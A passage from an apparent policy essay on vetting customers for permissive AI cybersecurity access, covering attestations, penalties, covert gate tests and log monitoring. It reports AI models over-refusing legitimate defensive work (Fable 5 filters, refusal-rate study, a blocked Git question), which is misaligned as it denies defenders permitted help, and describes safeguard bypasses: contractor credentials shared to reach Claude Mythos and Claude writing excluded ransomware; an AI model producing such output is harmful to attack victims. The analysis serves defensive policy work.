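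Those sums would deter a firm that expected to get caught. But around 80,000 companies hold the sort of defence information that MORSECORP did, and several of the nine settlements did not involve defence, so a contractor's chance of paying a settlement in any one year was tiny. This may help explain why so many contractors fell short of the requirements while the act was in force.

The act seldom applies to a private access contract because the applicant is paying Anthropic or OpenAI, not claiming federal money. A defence contractor that sent the same false security score to an AI company and to the Pentagon could be liable under the act for lying to the Pentagon, but not for lying to the company. The government usually has no part in these contracts, though Specialized Access may be an exception because US officials help Anthropic review the applications. Another federal law makes it a crime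 to lie knowingly in a matter within a federal agency's authority. Whether it covers answers on a private company's form would depend on how the agency uses them.

A provider can't impose the triple damages available under the False Claims Act, but it can offer a similar reward to whistleblowers. It could pay $50,000 to anybody who reports, with evidence, that a customer lied on its application, and require customers to tell their approved users about the offer. Most of the money would go to employees who risk retaliation. The Act protects whistleblowers from this, but a contract between the provider and the customer would protect them much less, even if the customer promised not to punish anyone for reporting. Some reports will come from people with a grudge, so the provider should investigate a report before acting on it.

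The act's reduced penalty for self-reporting is also worth copying. A company that reports its own violation within 30 days, before any action against it has begun, and cooperates fully may owe double damages instead of triple. A provider could likewise let a customer that corrects its own mistake keep its access.

### Whether sanctions change behaviour

The chemical industry has tried promises without penalties. After a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, Canada's chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. The main American association adopted it in 1988 and required all its members to follow its codes. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it didn't. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members in the programme's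 early years. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

Dirtier companies may have found it harder to improve for other reasons. The association never tried the same codes with penalties, so the study can't show that penalties would have worked, though it does show that a public promise by well-known companies was not enough.

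Members did better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care had considerably fewer accidents than similar plants whose owners did not. A plausible explanation is that an explosion is a disaster for the plant's owner, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If so, a provider can worry less about attestations that applicants use measures such as multi-factor authentication, which protects their own accounts. It should reserve its penalties for breaches of promises that mainly protect others, such as getting a system owner's permission before testing it.

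In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to looking for and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

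The last finding is troubling for anyone who relies on attestations to decide who gets access. A plant that promises to reform because it fears a fine may only want to avoid further attention from the regulator, and an applicant that ticks six boxes because the form requires it may be no more sincere. Because the plants chose whether to make the commitment, the study can't fully separate the effect of a threat from differences between the plants that were threatened and those that weren't. Still, it suggests that regular inspection is more effective than a stern warning on the attestation form.

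Microsoft's experience is closer to the AI companies' problem. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft software before the fixes come out, so they can prepare their own products. In March 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows appeared on a Chinese website, and the researcher who had found the flaw recognised his own data in it. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, saying it had broken its non-disclosure agreement. DPtech survived the expulsion and floated on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2019.

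We can't tell whether the expulsion deterred other members from leaking, because untraced leaks wouldn't appear in the record. But in July 2025, after hackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, the company investigated whether details had leaked through the programme. Bloomberg reported the following month that Microsoft had stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a written description when the fix came out.

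A threat of expulsion can do little to stop a company from handing something over when its own government orders it to, because disobeying the government would have worse consequences. The provider can only limit what the company could hand over, or refuse it access in the first place. This helps justify applying the new rule to members that had done nothing wrong, though it seems harsh.

### Punishing a large customer

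Removing a small customer costs a provider almost nothing, but removing a company that spends $20 million a year means losing that revenue, and the company knows it. The formula should therefore include the chance that the provider punishes a customer it catches. If a provider catches half of all false statements but punishes only one in ten of the large customers it catches, a large customer's chance of punishment is 5%, and the necessary penalty is again $4 million.

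OpenAI has been willing to drop a big customer at least once. In August 2026 it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a SpaceX-owned coding tool with about a million paying users, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing earlier breaches by companies owned by Elon Musk. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, the longest notice its contract allowed. But OpenAI had other reasons to end the relationship, because SpaceX also owns xAI, a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a customer such as a bank.

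Under OpenAI's contract, if OpenAI ends the agreement because of a customer's breach, whatever remains of the customer's minimum spending commitment falls due immediately. That is a real penalty for a customer with $2 million left to spend, and it means OpenAI can enforce its rules and still get paid. However, large customers often negotiate their own contracts and would probably try to remove this clause.

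A milder penalty may be easier to enforce. A provider can withdraw only the permissive access, so that a bank's red team loses the model that writes exploits but its call centre keeps its chatbot. The provider then keeps most of the revenue and has less reason to ignore a violation. The bank loses less too, but a penalty it expects to suffer will deter it more than a harsher one it thinks the provider won't impose.

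Small customers can have the opposite problem. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described losing Daybreak Blue through a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, reapplying as instructed, and being told they were ineligible. Support staff reportedly said that nobody could restore the earlier approval. This is one person's account, but a large company in the same position might well have called its account manager and received a different answer.

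Deciding the penalties before anyone knows which customer will face them helps with both problems. A provider might publish a schedule like this one.

| What happened | Permissive access | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reports its own mistake | Continues if the customer fixes the mistake within seven days | None |
| The provider finds an honest mistake | Stops until the customer proves it has fixed the mistake | The customer pays for a recheck |
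| The customer knowingly made a false statement | Ends, with no new application for two years from the company or its owners | A fixed sum for the cost of the investigation |
| The customer attacked a system without permission | Ends at once, along with the rest of the service | A report to the police and, where possible, a warning to the victim |

Choosing between the second row and the third is difficult because the provider has to judge what the customer knew. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should make that decision, and the customer should be able to appeal to someone else. The provider could also publish how many customers it moved into each row every year, grouped by how much they spent. If the third row contained forty small firms and no large ones for several years running, outsiders could reasonably ask why.

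## Testing the gate and watching those admitted

A provider hears much more about the honest firms it refuses than about the dishonest firms it admits, because the honest ones will complain or apply again while the dishonest ones will keep quiet. If it has admitted 500 organisations and caught two of them misusing the model, it can't tell from its records whether its gate is excellent or it has forty dishonest customers it hasn't noticed.

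A provider can estimate what share of impostors get through by sending its own reviewers false applications without warning them. If the reviewers approve five out of 20, the estimate is a quarter. The earlier examples with 20 untrustworthy applicants had to assume this figure. Investigators have run such covert tests on several gates outside AI.

### Sham companies and radioactive materials

In the United States, a company needs a licence to buy equipment containing certain radioactive materials, such as the moisture gauges used on building sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, the state government issues the licence. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in 2003 that terrorists might get material this way for a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. The NRC finished new guidance for its licence examiners in late 2006, and a Senate subcommittee asked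 GAO to find out whether it worked.

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to the subcommittee, describes how investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC for a licence and the other applied to a state. The NRC granted the licence in about four weeks. Before it did, an examiner tried to add a safeguard by telephoning the company and asking it to certify that it would bring its machines back to its office before moving them to a new site. The company had no office but sent the certification anyway, so the safeguard was only another self-attestation. Two suppliers then offered to sell the company machines containing enough radioactive material to reach category 3, the lowest of the three levels that international guidelines class as dangerous.

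The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office and storage space before granting anything, so the investigators withdrew. The state had required such visits for years. The NRC's guidance listed a visit as one of 12 things examiners could consider, and let them skip all 12 if they saw no reason for suspicion. Examiners should visit before judging whether an applicant is suspicious, because a competent impostor gives no reason for suspicion until somebody checks.

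The NRC suspended the licensing programme soon after GAO briefed it on 1 June 2007, and on 12 June it issued extra criteria for deciding when to visit or meet an applicant. It later told examiners to visit every applicant they didn't know.

GAO tried again with three new companies in the first half of 2015, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. This time the investigators rented premises but left them empty. Officials visited two of the companies and refused them licences. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reported that the official in the third case accepted the company's assurances without looking closely at important parts of the business, and the company got its licence. The instruction to visit was the same in all three cases, so the result depended on how closely the visitor looked. An AI provider that adds a video call to its application process could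 easily have the same problem if the reviewer spends the call listening to the applicant describe its controls.

The NRC responded with training. In 2019 it also clarified who counts as an unknown applicant and added security questions to the visits, and GAO closed that recommendation.

A third test, which began in 2020, targeted the sellers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators used shell companies and counterfeit licences to buy category 3 quantities from two vendors, then refused the deliveries. A third order failed because somebody recognised the licence as fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The obvious remedy is for sellers to confirm each licence with the regulator, which GAO had already recommended in 2016. The NRC drafted a rule to require this, but in March 2024 its commissioners failed to reach a decision.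 Two years later GAO still listed the recommendation as open. A covert test can expose a weakness in a few weeks, but the weakness may remain unless someone has the authority to fix it, and preferably a deadline.

### Front companies and false customers

GAO also tested private sellers, who are in some ways closer to an AI company. In *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, Kutz (2009) described how investigators used a front company and fictitious people to seek 12 sensitive items from American manufacturers and distributors. The items included a chip that can steer guided missiles and an engine computer for the F-16 fighter. The investigators bought ten and borrowed one. They didn't buy the last because it cost more than they wanted to spend, but the seller confirmed that they could have.

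In at least four of these cases, the investigators gave the seller a false end-user statement, a form on which the buyer describes the intended use or promises not to export the item. None of the four sellers discovered that this self-attestation was false. Two of them could have shown an inspector complete paperwork. One had trained its staff in export rules and hired consultants, and the other had looked up the invented buyer in public records and noticed nothing suspicious.

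These sales were legal and the sellers had no duty to check their customers, so the test measured how well voluntary checks worked, not whether companies obeyed the law. Few changes followed. One manufacturer stopped a distributor from selling its product because the distributor had skipped an agreed check. Another distributor said it would consider new controls for online sales, and several sellers thought their paperwork was already good enough. The NRC, which was legally responsible for its licences, shut down its programme within days, but nobody had the power to make the sellers act.

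The most lopsided result comes from companies that make DNA to order. With the FBI's approval, a team led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The customer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research, and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped the order.

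The suppliers broke no law either, and Esvelt was fairly sympathetic to them. Their trade group had asked Congress to regulate the industry, and the suppliers had nobody to ask which researchers were legitimate. The test tried each of the 38 suppliers only once, so it measures the industry as a whole but not the reliability of any one supplier. The testimony doesn't explain why two suppliers didn't ship, and they may not have detected the deception.

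American policy on DNA orders has since moved from attestation towards testing, though it is hard to tell how much this test contributed. Under a framework that took effect in October 2024, researchers with federal money could buy only from suppliers that attested to following it. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, an engineering biology consortium's plan to place test orders under various customer profiles, argued that only independent testing would show which suppliers actually followed the framework. In November 2026 the White House replaced the framework. Under the new policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government's standards institute, NIST, will test suppliers itself. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027 and applies only to buyers with federal funding,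 and NIST has to do the testing only if it has the money.

### How many tests an AI provider would need

Anthropic doesn't mention any covert test of the gate in its public description of its access programme, and it is unclear whether any AI company has published such a test. A company may well have run one without publishing the result. Until a result is published, outsiders can't quantify how often a false applicant would get permissive access.

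A provider that wanted such a number would need more tests than GAO ran. If a gate lets through a share *p* of false applicants, the chance that it refuses *n* of them in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses this formula to give the highest pass rate that would still leave a 5% chance of all attempts being refused.

| False applications, all refused | The true pass rate could still be as high as |
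|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The strictest target in the earlier example required a pass rate below 4%. A provider would need 74 refusals in a row to be reasonably confident of meeting this target. GAO's 2015 result, one success in three attempts, is compatible with a true pass rate from about 1% to 91%.

Tests that the gate fails are much more informative than tests it passes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped to rethink its process after issuing a single licence to a company without an office, because that failure revealed a specific step that nobody had taken. A provider with a small budget can therefore start with five or ten test applications to find out which checks its reviewers skip, and measure the precise pass rate later.

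Someone outside the review team should run the test, and the reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The test applications should vary in quality, since a gate that stops clumsy impostors may still admit careful ones. The provider should keep any approved test account from reaching the loosened model, much as GAO turned away its deliveries. It should also get legal advice and probably tell the police beforehand. Testers can't lawfully use forged passports, so these tests would largely miss the identity check.

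It is less obvious how much to publish. A detailed report would help the next impostor, but publishing nothing leaves customers and governments with only the provider's word. People working on DNA security face the same problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that by 2030, 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to stop criminals from working out from public information which suppliers are lax. An AI provider could pursue similar goals by publishing how many false applications it sent, how many got through and when it fixed the cause, without describing the applications.

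Covert tests also can't measure the risk from genuine professionals who turn to crime, as Ryan Goldberg did, because the test applicants are impostors. Submitting more applications won't change this. The provider can catch someone like him only after admission, by limiting what his account can do and watching how he uses it.

### What the software enforces and what stays unseen

The provider can enforce some requirements itself instead of trusting the customer to meet them. Anthropic's Console keeps permissive access off in a workspace (a separate area with its own users and keys) until the workspace's settings meet the tier's rules. Until 15 December 2026, for example, a workspace with Defense Access can use only API keys that expire within seven days.

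The software usually enforces something narrower than what the customer promised, though, as the table shows.

| Requirement | What Anthropic's software does | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly replacement of API keys | Accepts only keys that expire within seven days | Who has copied a key that still works |
| No more than 75 users, all from the team named in the application | Counts users, including every administrator, and cuts off access if there are too many | Whether each user is on the team, and whether colleagues share a login |
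| Internal work only | Limits access to the workspaces an administrator has chosen | Whether the people in that workspace are working for a client |
| Background checks | Nothing | Whether anybody ran them, and what they covered |
| Company-controlled devices | Nothing that Anthropic describes | Whose laptop it is |

Key expiry gives useful but limited protection. A key stolen at a random moment in its seven-day life will work for another three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to write an exploit. A thief who still has access to the customer's key storage can also copy the next key.

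On Enterprise plans and in the Console, an administrator can restrict permissive access to particular people. On a Team plan it applies to every user, so when a 40-person company gets Defense Access, its sales staff get it too. Anthropic advises customers to treat the access like any other privileged access and grant it only to people who need it, but a Team customer can't do so without changing plans.

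A provider could shrink the last column by comparing the list of users with the names in the application, which requires no new technology. It could also refuse logins from any computer without a device certificate, a small file that a company installs on its own machines. Background checks are harder to automate, but the provider could ask the screening company to confirm them for a sample of users.

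### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, the Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic evaluation contractor. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". But the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access. The Next Web wrote more cautiously that the contractor's employee "appears to have been involved".

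Vetting customers could hardly have prevented this failure of custody. The people in the group never applied for access, so no reviewer could have refused them. They got in through a supplier, and suppliers don't apply for access as customers do. None of these accounts suggests that any of the organisations Anthropic had selected did anything wrong. It is also difficult to imagine a background check by the contractor that would identify an employee who might share a login with friends on Discord.

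Fortune reported that the group had been using the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The group apparently didn't use the model for cyberattacks. That was lucky, but it also made the group harder to spot, because a system that looks for attempted attacks won't detect intruders who ask harmless questions. To notice them, a provider has to look for signs that the wrong person is using an account, such as logins from new places or a sudden change in the kind of work.

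A provider should therefore put its contractors under the same rules as its customers. Each contractor should have individual logins, short-lived credentials and a named person who confirms every month which users still need access. The provider could also test whether a contractor controls its logins by asking it, without notice, to account for everyone who used them in a particular week.

### Watching what customers do

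Anthropic uses the data it keeps on members of its access programme to look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious patterns in the traffic, and by default a person at Anthropic may then review the flags.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each exchange as it happens and then deleting it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at them together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key also look ordinary one at a time. For these reasons, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5.

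Logs kept for 30 days are enough to connect one week's sessions with the next week's, but Angelo Martino and Peter Williams got away with their crimes for years. If a victim discovers a break-in after three months, the log of how the attacker used the model will be gone. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic hasn't argued that 30 days is the right period.

Permissive access also makes monitoring harder because approved work can look like misuse. One of the signals Anthropic looks for is an attempt to develop offensive cyber capabilities, which is routine work for an approved red team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers with permissive access run 100,000 sessions a month and ten of them are misuse. A very good detector flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. Of the roughly 5,000 sessions it flags, nine are misuse, or about one in 550.

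An Anthropic employee reviewing those flags often can't tell from a session who owns the target, but the customer's head of security can probably find out quickly.

### Confidentiality, and who reads the flags

Many customers object to this monitoring for good reasons. A bank may hold non-public information about its clients, a law firm has privileged documents, and a drug company has safety reports. Strict rules often govern who may see such material. According to Anthropic, storing it with one more supplier also means notifying the customer's own clients and changing contracts. Security teams have a further worry, because a month of a red team's sessions is likely to contain a list of its employer's unfixed flaws, which would be very useful to anyone who broke into the provider's logs.

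Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced in September 2026, is an attempt to get around this. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic, but the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under encryption keys the customer controls. If the systems flag something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read anything. A company can choose customer storage, customer keys or fully automated review without the others. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

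Anthropic designed the policy with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security described them as a self-selected group of large buyers. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack.

EFS should work well when the customer is honest but something has gone wrong inside its organisation. If a thief steals a bank engineer's key, the bank is as keen to find out as Anthropic is, and its staff can recognise unusual activity faster than an outsider can. The same is true when a junior employee starts attacking systems without permission.

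Sending alerts to the customer works much less well if the person who receives them is the one misusing the model. Trenchant had Williams oversee the investigation into his own thefts, and a company that sends its alerts to the head of its red team could repeat the mistake. A company set up to misuse the model would ignore them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any duty for customers to report what they find, or any consequence if they find nothing month after month. It also doesn't give the length of the rolling window, which Help Net Security considered important for judging what the system could miss.

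A provider could reduce these risks without reading its customers' secrets. It could require that alerts go to at least two people, one of them outside the team that uses the model, and that the customer record a decision on each alert within, say, five working days. The provider would see the number of alerts and decisions but not their content. It could also store a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. This would show if the customer had changed or deleted the log, though it couldn't restore a deleted one. For serious alerts, the contract could name an independent reviewer with the clearances the customer's regulators require.

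### Customers who keep no data

On its help page for the access programme, Anthropic still described EFS as not yet generally available. In the meantime, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, meaning it analyses their requests and the model's answers and then discards them. This exemption also covers permissive access for internal work.

The access programme normally requires that people can review the automated flags, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies can use Claude, doesn't support that yet. For now, according to Anthropic, only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there. As a result, Anthropic doesn't keep the data of any customer with permissive access on Bedrock.

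Automatic checks still run during each of an exempt customer's sessions, but the provider can no longer connect sessions from different days. When it learns of a new kind of attack, it can't search past traffic for earlier examples. This can also hurt honest customers. If a flag looks serious, neither side has a record that could clear the firm, so the provider must either ignore the flag or suspend a customer that may have done nothing wrong.

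The exemptions also tend to go to large, regulated companies. These may well be the customers least likely to misuse a model deliberately, but that doesn't mean they can keep their credentials safe. A big bank has thousands of employees and contractors, and a thief who knew that nobody keeps records of its sessions would have good reason to prefer its credentials to those of a small firm whose data the provider retains.

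A provider could make the retention exemption depend on the tier. Confirming that a flaw is real carries less risk than routinely writing exploits, so the provider might allow zero retention for defensive work and require either ordinary retention or customer-held logs for red teams. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction by requiring retention for products that its customers sell to others. Some banks would probably refuse these terms and do without the stronger model for a while. If the provider gives in, it should at least require the bank to keep its own logs for a year, name the person responsible for them, and produce them if a victim or the police report an attack.

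## Deciding on an application, and the cost of refusing honest ones

A reviewer who has read the documents and made the phone calls still has to admit or refuse the applicant. Refusing an honest firm makes its work slower or worse, while admitting a dishonest one may cost a stranger far more. A provider that counts both costs should admit an applicant if:

odds of honesty × cost of refusing an honest applicant > extra harm a dishonest one could do

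"Extra" means harm the applicant couldn't have done with an ordinary model. Suppose a refusal costs an honest firm $20,000. At the earlier odds of 49 to 1, the left side comes to $980,000. The provider should then grant access that could add $500,000 of harm, but not access that could add $5 million, which would need odds above 250 to 1. Nobody knows these amounts precisely, but the rule explains why one applicant can deserve Defense Access but not Red Team Access, and why a provider can admit more people if it limits what each account can do.

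### Three invented applications

Three applicants write to Anthropic in December 2026. A bank wants Red Team Access for its 14 in-house testers. A two-year-old testing firm wants the same for its two testers, but has no accreditation, published research or credited findings. A lone bug bounty hunter wants Defense Access.

| Document | Identity | Custody | Intent | Check at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
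| Bank: entry in the banking regulator's register | Strong | None | Slight | The register, and whether the application came from the bank's own email domain |
| Bank: SOC 2 Type II report | Slight | Good, for the systems it covers | Slight | The auditor's licence, the system's boundaries and the exceptions |
| Bank: testers' certifications and a redacted test report | Links the team to the bank | None | Some, if the test was authorised | The issuers' directories, and the manager who approved the test |
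| Firm: business registration | Good | None | Slight | The company register, including the directors' names |
| Firm: website | Slight | None | None | The registered name and address |
| Firm: two OSCP certifications | Some, for the two testers | None | None | The issuer's directory, and a video call with both testers |
| Firm: client reference | Some | None | Fairly good | The client, on a number the reviewer finds independently |
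| Bank and firm: attestations to six controls | None | Depends on how specific they are | Slight | The login settings and the screening company |
| Hunter: passport and selfie | Strong | None | Slight | Persona's identity check |
| Hunter: list of credited findings | None until linked to the passport | None | Good | The software owners' pages and the CVE catalogue |

The SOC 2 report covers the bank's payments platform for the year to June 2026, but the red team works on a separate network. The report therefore suggests that the bank is competent, but the only evidence about custody of the model is the six attestations. The reviewer should ask for an export of the login settings for the 14 testers. The auditor also found that three former employees had kept their accounts for too long, so the reviewer may also want to ask when the red team last closed a departing member's account.

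The bank has little reason to attack anyone, but one of its 14 testers might have one, and none of the documents rules that out. Someone outside the team should therefore approve the tests and receive the misuse alerts.

The reviewer can grant Defense Access immediately and add Red Team Access for the 14 named people when the export arrives. Anthropic already gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest. If some of the 14 work for an outside testing company, that company has to submit its own application. If the team wants to attack the network that moves money between banks, it needs Specialized Access. If the head of the red team approves the team's own tests, the reviewer should wait until the bank changes that.

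**The testing firm.** The certifications prove skill, but the website is almost no evidence of anything, since anyone can make one. The attestation about background checks adds little, because the firm has only two testers and each has presumably checked the other. The client reference is much better evidence, because the client let the testers attack its systems and knows whether they kept to what it had agreed. The reviewer should ask the client whether they did, and check that the client isn't another company run by the firm's own directors.

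Custody is easier to check here than at the bank because there are only two testers and two laptops. The reviewer can watch both testers log in during the video call, which costs nothing and is more relevant than an audit report on a customer portal.

Suppose the firm's other documents put the odds that it is honest at 49 to 1. A genuine client reference with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 147 to 1, short of the 250 to 1 needed for full Red Team Access. But if limits on the account in its first three months cut the possible harm to $2 million, 100 to 1 is enough. The reviewer can admit the two testers with those limits and reconsider in March. Without a client reference from the past year, the firm should get only Defense Access. It should get no access if the client's phone number leads back to one of the testers.

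The firm needs separate approval from Anthropic for client work, but the company officer who signs off will be one of the testers, so the signature adds little assurance.

**The bug bounty hunter.** The hunter lists 14 findings at nine companies over four years, all under an online nickname. To link them to the passport, the reviewer can ask the hunter to put a code of the reviewer's choosing on the profile page. (Somebody could still have bought the profile, so it helps if at least one software owner credited the hunter by their real name.)

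This applicant has the fewest documents but arguably the best evidence about intent. The hunter reported 14 flaws to the owners, though we can't tell from the list whether they sold any others. Account security is the weak point, since someone who works alone has no colleague to notice a stolen login. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key would partly address that risk.

The reviewer should grant Defense Access, which covers independent bounty research within each programme's rules. If the hunter can't prove control of the profile, the reviewer should disregard the findings, but the passport and the description of the work may still be enough, because Anthropic doesn't require individuals to list findings. A credible report that the hunter had demanded money before revealing a flaw would be a reason to refuse. The hunter can't apply for an offensive tier, although OpenAI acknowledges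 that a few individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception.

### When two documents are one piece of evidence

Reviewers can easily count one fact more than once because applicants send several documents about it. A reviewer can catch this by imagining that the fact is false and asking which documents would become worthless.

The testing firm might send a contract, a redacted test report and a client reference, all from one job. If the client is a sham company, all three are worthless, so they count as one piece of evidence. A reviewer who gave the report and the reference a likelihood ratio of 3 each, instead of counting them once, would raise the odds from 147:1 to 441:1, and the firm would get full Red Team Access based on a single client.

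A reference from a second client is new evidence, but probably weaker than the first. Its likelihood ratio should compare honest and dishonest firms that already have one genuine reference. If 90% of those honest firms and 60% of the dishonest ones could produce another, the ratio is 1.5, and the odds that the applicant is honest rise only to about 220 to 1.

The bug hunter's findings need the same care, because 14 links might represent only five flaws. One flaw can appear on a bounty platform, on the software owner's thank-you page and in the CVE catalogue. The bank might add a bridge letter, in which managers state that nothing important has changed since the audit ended in June. This is another self-attestation, so it adds almost nothing if the same managers have already attested to the same controls.

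### What a strict gate costs honest applicants

At the €50,000 mentioned earlier, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate costs about €670 per person for a team of 75 and €25,000 per person for a firm of two. Anthropic accepts other evidence from small firms, but the evidence it lists still favours firms whose work is public. With one recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the invented firm would not need its four documents, but it may lack a credit only because its clients keep their flaws secret.

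Delays also hurt honest applicants. Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but it warns that high demand is slowing reviews, and approval to serve clients takes about another week. A small firm could easily wait three weeks before using the loosened model on a paying job. OpenAI's onboarding guide gives organisations no target review time.

Some honest applicants are stopped before anyone judges whether they can be trusted. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and being refused anyway. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't explain the result and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, reported that the passport check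 kept failing, and another user replied that it had worked on an iPhone or iPad after problems on Windows and Android. OpenAI now lets people try again if the verification page offers it, but its support staff still can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. People whose applications go smoothly rarely post about them, so these complaints don't show how common the failures are.

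Refusals can also change who wins business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage in security. A lone researcher probably can't lobby for two months the way a large company can.

Providers can reduce the harm of refusing honest applicants without admitting more people. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't give the model their own instructions, so the risk is much lower. This helps a hospital that wants its software patched, but not a tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic also set aside $35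 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidised access through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Credits help pay for using a model, but applicants still have to produce the evidence needed to get in.

### No gate, and stronger filters for everyone

A provider could stop screening applicants and give everyone the same model with strong safeguards. Nobody would have to prove anything, a forged certificate would be useless, and a thief who stole a bank's login would get no more access than any other user.

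Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came close to this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Defenders noticed, including Matt Suiche, a security veteran, who complained that even a request for secure code counted as security work and sent the user to a weaker model, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

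*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The three models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of requests for help securing a system, counting vague answers as refusals. The newest of the models dated from 2024, so today's rates may be quite different.

The students' own assurances made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have added such assurances to riskier requests, but when the researchers removed the assurances and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell to 13.7%. An attacker can also type "I'm authorised", so a provider has to check authorisation outside the conversation.

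Better filters could reduce needless refusals. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the request is. But the paper's example, a request to scan a private program for common flaws, could be routine maintenance or the start of a break-in. Strong filters are a sensible default for the general public, but penetration testers would still need an exception.

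### Identity checks and monitoring alone

Another option is to admit any adult with a valid passport and monitor how they use the model. This is quick and cheap, treats a lone researcher much like a bank, and judges people by their conduct. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI (2026) similarly argued that looking across an account's conversations helps to distinguish persistent abuse from legitimate work that uses the same techniques.

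Anthropic's lowest tier is already close to this for individuals. An earlier version of the programme, which had a single level of access, shows how this approach can fail. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), who does red team work, described how Claude blocked a question about settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic approved Helton within days, and Claude then wrote ransomware on request, although the approval excluded it. Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic has since redesigned the programme, so this is better evidence about the approach than about the current tiers.

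Monitoring also flags innocent people. In a forum post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter claimed that OpenAI had closed their account after they pasted in the résumés of candidates for red team jobs, then rejected their appeal with a form letter. Only OpenAI knows whether the résumés were the reason. If a provider didn't vet customers before giving them access, it would know less about each one when it judged a suspicious session, and would probably make more of these mistakes.

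The bigger weakness is that a criminal needs only one working exploit and may have it before anyone looks at the alert. Identity checks with monitoring are therefore reasonable for a defensive tier, where one bad session does limited harm, but much riskier for a model that routinely writes exploits.

### Approval by government

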